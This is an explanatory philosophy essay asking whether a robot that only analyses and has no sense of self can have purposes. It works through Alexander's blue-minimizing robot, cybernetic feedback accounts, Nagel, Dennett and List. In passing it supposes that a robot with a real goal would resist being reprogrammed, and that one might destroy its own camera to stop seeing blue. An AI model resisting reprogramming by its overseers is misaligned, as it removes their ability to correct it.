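# Can a robot that only analyses, and has no sense of self, have purposes?

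## The robot, the question and the terms

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a purpose. Some hold that a system has one if its behaviour keeps tending towards the same result. Others require an internal goal that guides its behaviour, a plan it has committed itself to, or a conscious subject who cares how things turn out. Humans usually have all of these features, so the differences rarely matter in daily life, but they matter for machines because an engineer can build a device with only some of them. A robot that only analyses its surroundings and has no sense of self is about the simplest case an engineer could build.

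Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a similar machine. It has a camera and a laser on a turret, and its whole program is one repeated routine. The robot rolls forward a fixed distance and sweeps the camera round, computing the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the place shown by the blue patch in the image, and moves on.

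Anyone watching would say the robot exists to eliminate blue things. Perhaps surgeons use it to burn away cancer cells they have marked with blue dye, or a government department built it to fight terrorists in blue uniforms. Alexander then questions this description.

Alexander places the robot in a room with a grey projector, which throws a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. When the camera passes over the projector, it detects no blue, so the laser stays off. When the camera reaches the hologram, the robot fires and the beam goes straight through. The same thing happens every time the robot enters the room. It never shoots the projector, although destroying it would reduce the amount of blue in the room. Alexander then gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how hologram projectors work. The robot still shoots the hologram, because the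 module has no control over the code that fires the laser.

In the other test, somebody fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does not resist unless the person is wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things rather than correcting for the lens. The intelligent module would notice the change. If it had concluded from watching its own conduct that its mission was to destroy blue things, it might be horrified and might wonder why it no longer had the will to do so.

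Alexander concludes that it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimizer at all. He thinks that saving the label with a more complicated goal, such as minimizing whatever currently registers as blue except holograms, would be like overfitting a curve. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it does not rank outcomes and choose the action that leads to the best one. The department that built the robot wanted to remove blue objects, but in his view that aim was lost once the programmers had turned it into code.

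A commenter under the essay objected that the robot is a simple control system whose goal is to keep the number of blue objects at zero, and that it is still one even when it fails because its laser cannot harm a blue object. Alexander replied that a robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since the change would leave more terrorists alive, whereas the blue-shooting robot would let anyone rewrite its program. By then, much of the disagreement was about the word "goal". Alexander granted that the robot does have goals by the commenter's definition, and said he would then restate his thesis to say that its goals are neither independent of context nor reflective.

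### Five senses of "purpose"

An *assigned purpose* is what a maker or user wants a thing for, as a clock is for telling the time. A thing can have one regardless of how it works inside, so even a doorstop has one. Alexander's robot has one too, if the department built it to fight terrorists, and it keeps that purpose even while the lens makes it shoot at yellow raincoats. Another commenter said that the designer and the robot work towards the same end, but only the designer intends it.

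*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that tends towards one end state and adjusts when something disturbs it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, pioneers in the study of feedback control, with showing that this can be a structural property of a system, which senses a gap between its current state and a target state and acts to reduce it. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The robot does something similar when a fresh blue object is put in its path, because it fires again, but it does not adjust to a new lens. Whether its behaviour counts as goal-directed therefore depends on which disturbances are considered.

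A *represented goal* is an inner state that stands for an outcome and helps to select behaviour because the system predicts that the behaviour will bring about that outcome. A route planner has one, at least on a generous reading, because it stores a destination, works out where various roads would lead, and uses the results to choose among them. The blue threshold in Alexander's program is a poor candidate because the program applies it to the present image and never compares what would happen if the laser fired with what would happen if it did not. One commenter imagined a version that does predict the effect of its shots.

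Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether there is such a state. The entry *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kim Sterelny's argument that a drive, a more basic mechanism that need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. For example, a hungry animal walking towards food might have either.

An *intention* is a commitment to do something, which settles what to do and guides further planning. A woman may want both to spend August in Rome and to spend it finishing a book. Once she intends to go to Rome, she stops weighing the two and starts looking for flights. Donald Davidson, who shaped the modern philosophy of action, at first held that having an intention is just having a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now think that intentions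 cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman's work on planning is the usual reference for this view.

The remaining sense is a *purpose that matters to its bearer*, meaning a goal whose success or failure is good or bad for the system that has it. A goal might matter in several ways, one of which is through feeling. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of liability for AI agents, counts them as goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. It declines to claim that they want anything in the "thick sense", in which having a goal thwarted might feel like something.

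Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, focus on survival instead. In the most widely used enactivist formulation, set out in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), an agent's norms must come from its own conditions of existence. A bacterium that fails to reach food dies, whether or not it feels anything. Nothing in Alexander's description gives his robot either kind of stake in hitting its targets.

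These senses do not build on one another. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, credit bacteria with an intrinsic goal, the continuation of their own existence, without supposing that a bacterium represents any goal. The route planner does represent a goal, the destination, but it loses nothing if the driver never gets there.

Someone who asks whether a machine has *meaningful* purposes could mean any of these except the assigned purpose, which hardly anyone would deny to a machine. Recent writing on AI sets very different requirements. *How to Count AIs* requires only behaviour. Fourie cites the philosopher Christian List's definition of an intentional agent as one that represents the world both as it is and as it would prefer it to be, and can act on its surroundings in light of the two. This definition requires something like a represented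 goal and doesn't mention experience. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies that AI systems have agency "in a meaningful sense" and requires much more: an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. Two people could agree on every fact about how a system works and still give opposite answers if one used List's definition and the other used the requirements in *AI Narrative Breakdown*.

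### Only analysing, and lacking a sense of self

The question places two restrictions on the robot. The first is that it only analyses, which limits what it does. To *analyse* here means to form or report estimates of how things are or will be, without selecting the output for its effects. The second is that it has no sense of self, which limits what it represents. A *sense of self* here means representing oneself as oneself, in the way the word "I" expresses, and not merely as one object among others. Either restriction can hold without the other.

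| | No sense of self | Sense of self |
|---|---|---|
| **Only analyses** | A program that computes tomorrow's weather | Strawson's Weather Watchers, immobile creatures who observe the weather |
| **Does more than analyse** | Alexander's robot, without the side module | An adult planning and making a journey |

Alexander's robot belongs in the lower row because, after analysing an image, it burns a hole in something with its laser. If the laser were replaced with a printer that reported the blue value of each image, the robot would only analyse. It has no sense of self with either device.

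The Weather Watchers come from *Mental Reality* (1994), a book by the philosopher Galen Strawson, who imagines creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have thoughts, sensations and hopes, but they cannot act and have no disposition to act. We can add that each of them thinks of itself as "I". Strawson was arguing against the idea that wanting something consists in being disposed to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire illustrates that idea with Janet, who craves a yellow mango but is not willing to go shopping for one. On this theory, she still wants it because she would get one if it were more convenient. A Weather Watcher has no such disposition, yet it seems to want sunshine.

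Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against the dispositional view but finds no real argument for Strawson's own account of wanting. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, also defends the separation of desires from dispositions. The Weather Watchers don't quite fit the cell in the table, because they hope for sunshine, and hoping is not estimating. A Weather Watcher that only observed and predicted the weather, with no preferences about it, would fit exactly. The intelligent module in Alexander's robot also comes close, since it observes the robot's conduct and draws conclusions about itself but doesn't move anything.

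### Four things that people call a self

"Self" is at least as hard to define as "purpose". In its least demanding sense, a self is a system's model of its own body or states. Alexander's program, as he describes it, contains no such model, but a memory cell that recorded the turret's angle would be the beginning of one. In *The self and conscious experience*, Marchetti (2024) lists several similarly undemanding scholarly definitions, including a biological self such as the immune system and a "predicting organ" that lets an agent anticipate the outcome of its actions. He notes that even robots may have a self under the "predicting organ" definition. He accepts all these definitions as legitimate but objects that they explain little about human beings, whose selves he thinks develop through conscious experience.

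People also use the word for a location from which one perceives. *Why are dreams interesting for philosophers?* distinguishes a weak first-person perspective, which is purely geometrical, from stronger kinds that involve attention or thought. The weak kind needs a point of origin for the scene, which a camera image already has. For humans, "where I am" can mean where my body is or the place from which I seem to perceive, and *The Sense of 1PP-Location Contributes to Shaping the Perceived Self-location* treats these as separate contributions to the feeling of being somewhere.

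Philosophers usually define self-consciousness as consciousness of oneself as oneself, and the PhilPapers summary on self-consciousness connects this with thoughts of the form "I am F". A person who sees a shabby figure in a mirror and fails to recognise the reflection as his own is aware of someone who happens to be himself, but he does not yet think "I am shabby". A commenter on Alexander's essay remarked that a blue-tinted mirror would make the robot shoot itself. The robot would detect blue in its own reflection, and nothing in its program could distinguish that reflection from any other patch of blue. The thought "I" may need neither a view of one's body nor a place in the perceived world. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a newly created person floating in a void with every sense disabled, and argued that this Flying Man would still be aware of himself, as the Stanford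 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-consciousness recounts.

Finally, there is the feeling of being someone, which *“I” and “Me”* describes as the conscious experience of being "me". Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience as a person lives through it, speak of *pre-reflective* self-consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* explains that this is present whenever someone sees, remembers or feels thirsty, and that these philosophers distinguish it from recognising oneself in a mirror, saying "I" or telling one's life story.

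Millière (2020), in *The varieties of selflessness*, divides the conscious forms more finely. His six forms are thinking of oneself as oneself and being conscious of one's location, body, bodily actions, mental states and mental actions as one's own. He leaves out unconscious models of the body because he is concerned only with what experience contains. He argues that none of the six is necessary for consciousness, which many phenomenologists would reject. The sense of self defined above corresponds most closely to his first form, the thought "I", which a robot could lack even if it had a detailed model of its own arm.

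### Consciousness and functionalism

*Consciousness* is subjective experience. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a doorstop. Being conscious in this sense is different from being awake, being clever or being able to report on one's own states, although in people these often go together. Strawson insists that consciousness has nothing intrinsically to do with intelligent behaviour, and that no amount of smart behaviour could prove its presence, but one can accept the definition without accepting those claims.

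*Functionalism* is the view that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is is its causal role, whatever it is made of. The role consists of what causes the state, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it produces. Pain, for example, is caused by injury and causes distress, a wish for it to stop, and flinching. If functionalism is true of beliefs and desires, then a computer state that played the whole role of a desire would be a desire. Fourie reports List's view that agency can exist in biological, social and electronic "hardware", and this view fits well with functionalism. But a philosopher can be a functionalist about desires without being one about experience, and can hold that a machine might want something while leaving open whether it feels anything.

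## Accounts that find purpose in behaviour

If purpose is defined by behaviour, we can ask whether a machine has one without first settling what it feels or how it works inside. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried this approach in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). (Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve.) They wanted to make purpose a respectable idea in science again and to apply it to machines and animals alike. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback.

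### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object by comparing its input with its output, and they deliberately ignore its structure. Input is any outside event that modifies the object, and output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. They define "behaviour" as any change in the object's relation to its surroundings that someone could detect from outside. This definition is too broad to be useful, so they divide behaviour into kinds.

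"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, even if the object stored that energy earlier. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird's behaviour is also passive, because the bird steers using energy that stays outside it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour *purposeful* if someone can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, such as a torpedo's collision with a ship.

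They then divide purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. In engineering, feedback means returning some of a machine's output to it as input. The feedback is positive if the returned signal adds to the original, as it may in an amplifier. They use a narrower sense, *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour and signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A frog striking at a fly gets no such signals during the strike, which is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles. They still count the strike as purposeful, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They seem to reconcile the two by requiring only that signals from the goal arrive at some time, and the frog did see the fly before it struck.

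The last division splits feedback-controlled behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it forecasts only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must also predict the stone's path, which makes the prediction second-order, and archery requires a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of what separates humans from other mammals.

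"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses these divisions to reject the common opinion that all machines are purposeful. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands keep moving without reaching any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but the target doesn't affect how the gun works, and its owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because the ship's position keeps altering the torpedo's course. The paper therefore calls such a torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". In this report's terms, the clock and the gun have only an assigned purpose, whereas the torpedo also shows goal-directed behaviour.

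Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", answers the objection that a clock reaches a final condition when it breaks down. If a wall clock stops at eleven, she argues, the position of its hands is irrelevant to understanding how it ran before, whereas nobody can explain the torpedo's turns without mentioning the ship.

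This account does not require a sense of self, and the torpedo has none. The restriction to analysis matters much more. The version of Alexander's robot with a printer instead of a laser would supply its own energy and so behave actively, but like the clock it would not be working towards any final condition.

### Voluntary activity

Rosenblueth and colleagues also base the concept of purpose on something that doesn't seem behavioural, the awareness of voluntary activity. When a man decides to drink from a glass, he selects the purpose and the movements follow automatically, without his commanding each muscle in turn. They call this purpose a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. An experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain also produces movement, but in their view he activates only the output pathways, not a purpose.

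This fits badly with a method that ignores what is inside the object. An arm moved by an electrode and an arm moved by its owner could trace the same path, yet the authors hold that only the owner's movement has a purpose. They could reply that a nudge would reveal the difference, since a man who wants a drink corrects for the nudge and the electrode does not. That reply keeps the test behavioural, but awareness then plays no part in it. One could also read them as saying only that people first get the idea of purpose from their own actions and can then apply it more widely, as people first got the idea of force from pushing and pulling. On this reading the torpedo needs no awareness. But the authors would still need to show that the torpedo shares the feature that makes human actions purposeful, and they do little more than note that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms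 has appeared so far.

### Feedback in numbers

A short calculation shows how negative feedback brings a system to a goal and how it can fail to. Let *x* be the system's present position and *g* the goal. Let *K*, the gain, be the size of the correction relative to the remaining error. The rule is:

x(next) = x + K(g − x)

Suppose the goal is 20 and the system starts at 10. With a gain of 0.5, the system corrects half of the error of 10 and moves to 15. The error is now 5, so the next correction is 2.5. With a gain of 2.2, the first correction is 22, which carries the system past the goal to 32. The error is now 12, so the next correction is 26.4 in the opposite direction, which takes the system to 5.6.

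| Step | Position with K = 0.5 | Position with K = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 32 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 37.28 |

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − K, where K is the gain. A gain of 0.5 halves the error every time. A gain of 2.2 multiplies it by −1.2, so the system overshoots the goal and ends up a fifth further from it. The system settles at its goal of 20 only if the gain is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, it would swing between 10 and 30 forever.

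Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots by more each time. They compare it with a patient who has a disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. At rest the patient shows no obvious disturbance. Asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, he moves it in swings that grow as the glass approaches his face, and the water spills. The likeness led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. (Their explanation concerns continuous feedback with too little damping, so the rule above, which moves in separate steps, is a simplification.)

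The patient wants to drink, and nobody would say he had lost his purpose because he spilled the water. Yet his hand, like the system with the gain of 2.2, does not tend towards the goal. Each correction is in the right direction, but the result gets worse. If goal-directed behaviour must tend towards its end state, this behaviour is not goal-directed. But "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by the error, and the patient's behaviour meets that definition. Behaviour controlled by an error usually gets closer to the goal, but it doesn't have to. An observer who checks only where the behaviour ends up will miss the error control when the behaviour gets no closer to the goal.

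### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that under its definition even a static object shows "behaviour" if other things move around it, as a milestone does whenever a car goes by. He also complained that the paper never defines "correlation". In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so almost any state in which an object ends up would qualify as a goal. Taylor doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

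Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed his objections, which also covered their concept of vagueness and their statement that a system may reach a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They defended themselves mainly by insisting on the behavioural method. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

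They also denied that a machine's goal is whatever its designer had in mind. According to Tugby's *Teleology*, they pointed out that a complex weapon could turn out to be disposed to kill targets that nobody intended. An engineer watching such a weapon would have to say that it was homing in on the wrong thing, whatever the designer had planned. This is a good reply to the suggestion that talk of a machine's goal is only an indirect way of talking about its maker.

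They were less successful at keeping the class of purposeful things small. Tugby notes that they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful. A displaced compass needle swings back to north, but the energy for the swing seems to come from whoever displaced it, so it is hard to see how the needle's behaviour could be active by the 1943 standard.

Taylor accepted the rebuke that he had offered no account of purpose himself, but thought that fundamental questions remained. One of his points was that a person doesn't have to infer his purpose from watching his own behaviour. The man reaching for the glass knows what he is after before his arm moves. A behavioural theorist can reply that this is a special way of learning about something that also shows in behaviour. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had made awareness the basis of the concept of purpose, so they could not easily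 dismiss Taylor's point.

Taylor's objections to the definitions are easy to answer. Requiring that the object itself do something, as the "active" class in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" already does, would exclude the milestone. His doubt about how to identify the goal was harder to answer, and later critics concentrated on it.

### Missing goals and multiple goals

The philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that the 1943 account is unclear about what a goal is. As Rózsahegyi explains Scheffler's reasoning, the account defines the goal as a final condition but also describes signals from the goal as guiding the behaviour along the way. A final condition lies in the future and cannot send signals now, so the goal must be the object that the system will end up in a certain relation to, such as the ship. The examples in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply support this reading, since they named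 the source of the sound as the goal of an acoustic torpedo and the rabbit as the goal of a mechanical dog that chases it.

If the goal is an object, it has to exist, which raises Scheffler's problem of the missing goal object. A torpedo fired into an empty stretch of sea may search for a ship in the usual way, even though there is no ship to send it signals. Tugby gives the example of scientists who look for a chemical element that does not exist. Their work has a goal, although the element cannot be sending them signals.

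Rózsahegyi does not think that the goal can be the object. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed that one light-sensitive machine may seek the light and another avoid it. Both machines receive signals from the same lamp, so the lamp alone cannot make their goals different. She concludes that the goal is a relation between the machine and the lamp that depends on how the machine is built, and that explaining why anyone built it that way requires mentioning human purposes. Even so, the machine itself may still be goal-directed. Tugby grants that a programmer's aims typically cause a missile to be goal-directed, but adds that this is compatible with goal-directedness being a feature of the missile itself.

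Scheffler's other problem is multiple goals. The same behaviour may lead to several results, and the behaviour alone does not show which is the goal. A torpedo that closes in on a ship also closes in on the ship's engine, the noise the engine makes, and the patch of sea floor below. A similar difficulty arises when the behaviour produces no result. Tugby describes nights when his baby son cried and both parents slept through it. The boy may have wanted milk, a cuddle or a game, and the crying would have sounded the same. Tugby stresses that this is more than a gap in knowledge, because if behaviour is all there is to having a goal, no further fact could make milk the right answer.

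### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of biology had meanwhile been working on a better description of the behaviour itself. Ernest Nagel gave the best-developed version, which rests on two properties. A system is *plastic* with respect to a state if it can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. It is *persistent* if it changes its behaviour when something threatens to keep it from that state. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both properties with the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks, the kidneys take water out of the blood faster. If it sweats, the muscles release more water into it.

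Nagel made this precise by listing the parts of the system that affect the goal state and the condition each is in. He calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of its goal state when the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed towards the goal if the other parts then change in ways that restore that state, or at least bring the system back on course. The wider the range of primary variations it can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

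This repairs several faults in the 1943 definition. It replaces the words "may be interpreted" with something an experimenter can test by blocking one route after another. It also helps to identify which of several results is the goal, as long as an experiment can separate them. If a second vessel plays a recording of the ship's engine and the torpedo turns towards that vessel, the torpedo's goal was the noise and not the ship. Some results cannot be separated this way, such as reaching the ship and reaching the place where the ship is.

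A missing goal object is a harder problem, because a system cannot show several routes to something that isn't there. The natural remedy is to ask what the system *would* do. Scheffler's example is a dog shut in a cave, pawing at the door. Even if the door never opens, one can say that the dog's goal is to get out, because it would leave if the door opened. Tugby then supposes that it is freezing outside. When the door opens, the dog feels the cold and stays. It had been trying to get out, and changed its goal only when it felt the cold. One could add the condition that the dog's goal does not change, but then the definition of a goal would contain the word "goal". Asking what the dog would do under "ideal" conditions is also circular, because one has to know the goal to tell which conditions are ideal. Some theorists respond by requiring the system to contain a representation of its goal,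 which gives up the purely behavioural approach.

The two properties also seem to apply to too many things. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl, from any direction, rolls back to the bottom. A pendulum in a gust of wind returns to its lowest point. Both are plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone would say that the marble has a goal.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables be independent of one another. His model was the governor of a steam engine, in which spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two are linked only because someone has linked them. In the marble's case, by contrast, the laws of motion fix both the disturbing and the restoring force.

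Bedau argues that this requirement fails under every reading he can find. If it means that at least two independent variables must affect the system, a pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because temperature changes the length of the band. If it means that there must be two independent restoring forces, a magnet under a steel bob supplies the second. If it means that taking the system apart must destroy the balance of forces, a marble in a bowl meets it, because smashing the bowl destroys that balance. None of this gives the pendulum or the marble a goal. Bedau proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be good for something or someone. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as before, but it now contributes to one of the animal's goals.

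These cases count against a behavioural account only to the extent that one is sure a marble has no goal. Tugby points out that if directedness comes in degrees, one could accept that the marble has a very small amount of it, since it compensates for pushes inside the bowl and for nothing else. He also notes that requiring negative feedback would exclude marbles and pendulums, which have no sensor and no loop from output back to input. The 1943 classification could exclude them too, because the energy that returns the marble comes from the push, which makes its behaviour passive. But both ways of excluding them rely on facts about internal workings as well as behaviour.

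### The intentional stance

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow were embarrassed by the phrase "may be interpreted" in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on the idea behind it, starting in 1971 and drawing the work together in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the laws of physics and the thing's material make-up. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it keeps time. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational agent.

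To take the intentional stance towards a thing, one first decides to treat it as rational. One then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been able to perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Finally, one predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Most people do this when they play against a chess computer. They cannot follow its circuits or program, so they assume that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, and they expect it to move the queen.

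Dennett claims that having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this account, behaviour can have a purpose even when the goal object is missing. A dog may paw at a door because it believes that its owner is outside, even if the owner isn't there. The account is also consistent with the dog that stays in the cave, since its beliefs about the weather changed when the door opened.

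A thermostat is about the simplest candidate. One can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder than that, and therefore switches on the boiler. Dennett accepts this description but considers it limited, because nothing ties the device to rooms or to heat. Connected to other instruments, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank. Dennett imagines gradually adding a camera that can spot people shivering, then a way of being told how cold it is, then knowledge of where the house stands and how to order fuel. Each addition reduces the number of situations the device would fit and makes the description of its beliefs more specific. He finds no point in the series where a mere device turns into something that really has beliefs.

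The obvious worry is that this makes purposes too easy to attribute. One could say of a lectern that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there. Dennett answers that describing the lectern this way yields no predictions we didn't already have. Taking the intentional stance towards a program that computes tomorrow's weather doesn't help much either. If the program wanted accurate forecasts, we would expect it to look for better data when its readings were poor, but an ordinary weather program processes whatever it receives.

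Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that the patterns used in such predictions exist whether or not anyone notices them, so purpose, on this view, is not only in the mind of the person making the predictions. He proposes that a set of data contains a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a complete listing. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Certain groups of cells, known as gliders, keep their shape and travel across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what will happen far faster than someone who computes every cell, but will occasionally be wrong when gliders collide with other debris.

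Dennett makes the same point about people with a story about a Martian who can predict everything from physics. A woman's husband calls to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. A human bystander can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, so the human's success would look like a miracle to him. Dennett thinks the Martian is missing something real.

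Bedau raises three objections to the idea that a system is goal-directed only relative to human interest in it. If so, no goal-directed systems would have existed before people did, and undiscovered forms of life would have no goals. A person who became fascinated by a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl would also give the marble a goal. Dennett can answer all three objections, though Bedau was not writing about him. A predictor could have anticipated the behaviour of animals that lived before humans by attributing desires to them, and could do the same for undiscovered creatures in the deep sea. But the fascinated person can predict the marble just as well without mentioning desires.

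On these accounts, a robot's purposes still depend partly on the observer. Shorter descriptions of behaviour tend to be less accurate, and how many mistakes are acceptable depends on what the description is for. Someone hurrying past Alexander's robot can usefully assume that it wants to destroy blue things, but someone planning to hide behind a hologram needs to know about its program. Dennett accepts that two people might ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same creature and predict its behaviour equally well, with no further fact to settle who is right. A critic who thinks that the crying baby wanted one particular thing would see this as a reason to reject the theory, though Dennett's view seems right for a thermostat.

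### What a behavioural test cannot distinguish

Enough behavioural tests can separate any two systems that would behave differently somewhere, but no such test can separate two that would respond in the same way to everything. For example, a program might follow the feedback rule by storing the number 20, subtracting its position from it, and adding half the difference to its position. Another program might halve its position and add 10. From 10, both go to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and they agree from every other starting point because x + 0.5(20 − x) and 0.5x + 10 are equal. Yet only the first program compares its position with a target, and the number 20 appears nowhere in the second. A marble creeping back through thick syrup to the bottom of a shallow bowl could produce the same series of positions, if one measured them at equal intervals.

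Observing a system's behaviour can establish that it tends towards an end state and compensates for disturbances, but not whether it contains a represented goal, whether it has formed an intention, or whether failure would be bad for it. Rosenblueth and Wiener used the car that chases a man to argue that such differences do not matter to the analysis of behaviour. They were right about behaviour, because if mechanical controls copied the driver's steering exactly, nobody could tell from the car's movements whether anyone inside wanted to kill the man.

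## Accounts that find purpose in inner states, and whose purpose it is

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai proposed a second robot that behaves exactly like Alexander's but works differently inside. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will change the cell's colour. Its *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, gives a negative number to the existence of blue cells.

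Suppose the rule subtracts one point for every blue cell, and the grid contains three. The robot predicts two blue cells if it fires and three if it doesn't, so it compares −2 with −3 and fires. In the room with the projector, it shoots at the hologram on every visit, as Alexander's robot does, because failure doesn't change its prediction.

The two robots look the same from outside, but an engineer who opened them could tell them apart. She could reverse the preference in Dai's robot without changing its predictions, and it would stop shooting at blue things. She could also keep the preference and make the robot predict that its shots have no effect. Firing and not firing would then both score −3, so it would have no reason to fire. Alexander's robot has no separate preference or prediction for her to change, because a blue reading above the threshold directly triggers the laser.

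Unlike behaviourists, functionalists consider how a system's inner states affect one another, so they can say that Dai's robot represents a goal and Alexander's does not. Dai's robot needs very little self-representation to do this. It must track where its laser points, but the grid need not include the robot.

The goal is harder to identify. Dai asked what his robot "actually wants", given that the real world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter answered that it wants to minimize the number of blue cells in its current model of the world, but that this probably matches no coherent ranking of real outcomes. Another thought that it wants to avoid *seeing* blue, and that with a good enough model it would find a mirror and burn out its own camera.

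These answers lead to different behaviour only if the robot can predict what would happen to its camera. If its utility function counts blue readings, destroying the camera is ideal, but if it counts blue things in the modelled world, destroying the camera removes none of them. Dai's wording favours the count of blue things, but his robot has no way to consider the other option. A third commenter thought the question unimportant because the robot doesn't care what it actually wants, while people do care because they can reflect on their wants. That seems right, but the robot still has a preference that guides its behaviour, even if nobody can say exactly which feature of the real world the preference is about.

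### Beliefs, desires and the capacity to act

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as one that has representational states for how things are, motivational states for how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. In Dai's robot, the grid, the utility function and the laser fill these roles.

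The conditions mention neither a self nor consciousness. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines a desire as a representation of a target state, a ranking of possible states, or an assignment of utility to them, so "would like" need not imply a feeling.

List also applies his conditions to companies, courts and states, and he regards a company as in effect an artificial intelligence made of people. He argues that social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of some organised groups without treating them as agents. He adds that if we have to ascribe a property to a thing to explain what it does, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has that property. On this view, some firms really do have goals. Pedestrians on a street and workers on strike do not form agents, because we can explain what they do through the individuals.

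List's position is stronger than Dennett's. Dennett holds that being predictable from the intentional stance makes something a believer, whereas List treats predictability only as evidence. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that somebody can drive but doesn't make them able to. The intentional stance predicts Dai's robot and Alexander's equally well, so Dennett has to give them the same status. List can say that the predictions are misleading about Alexander's robot, because it has no motivational state for its program to use.

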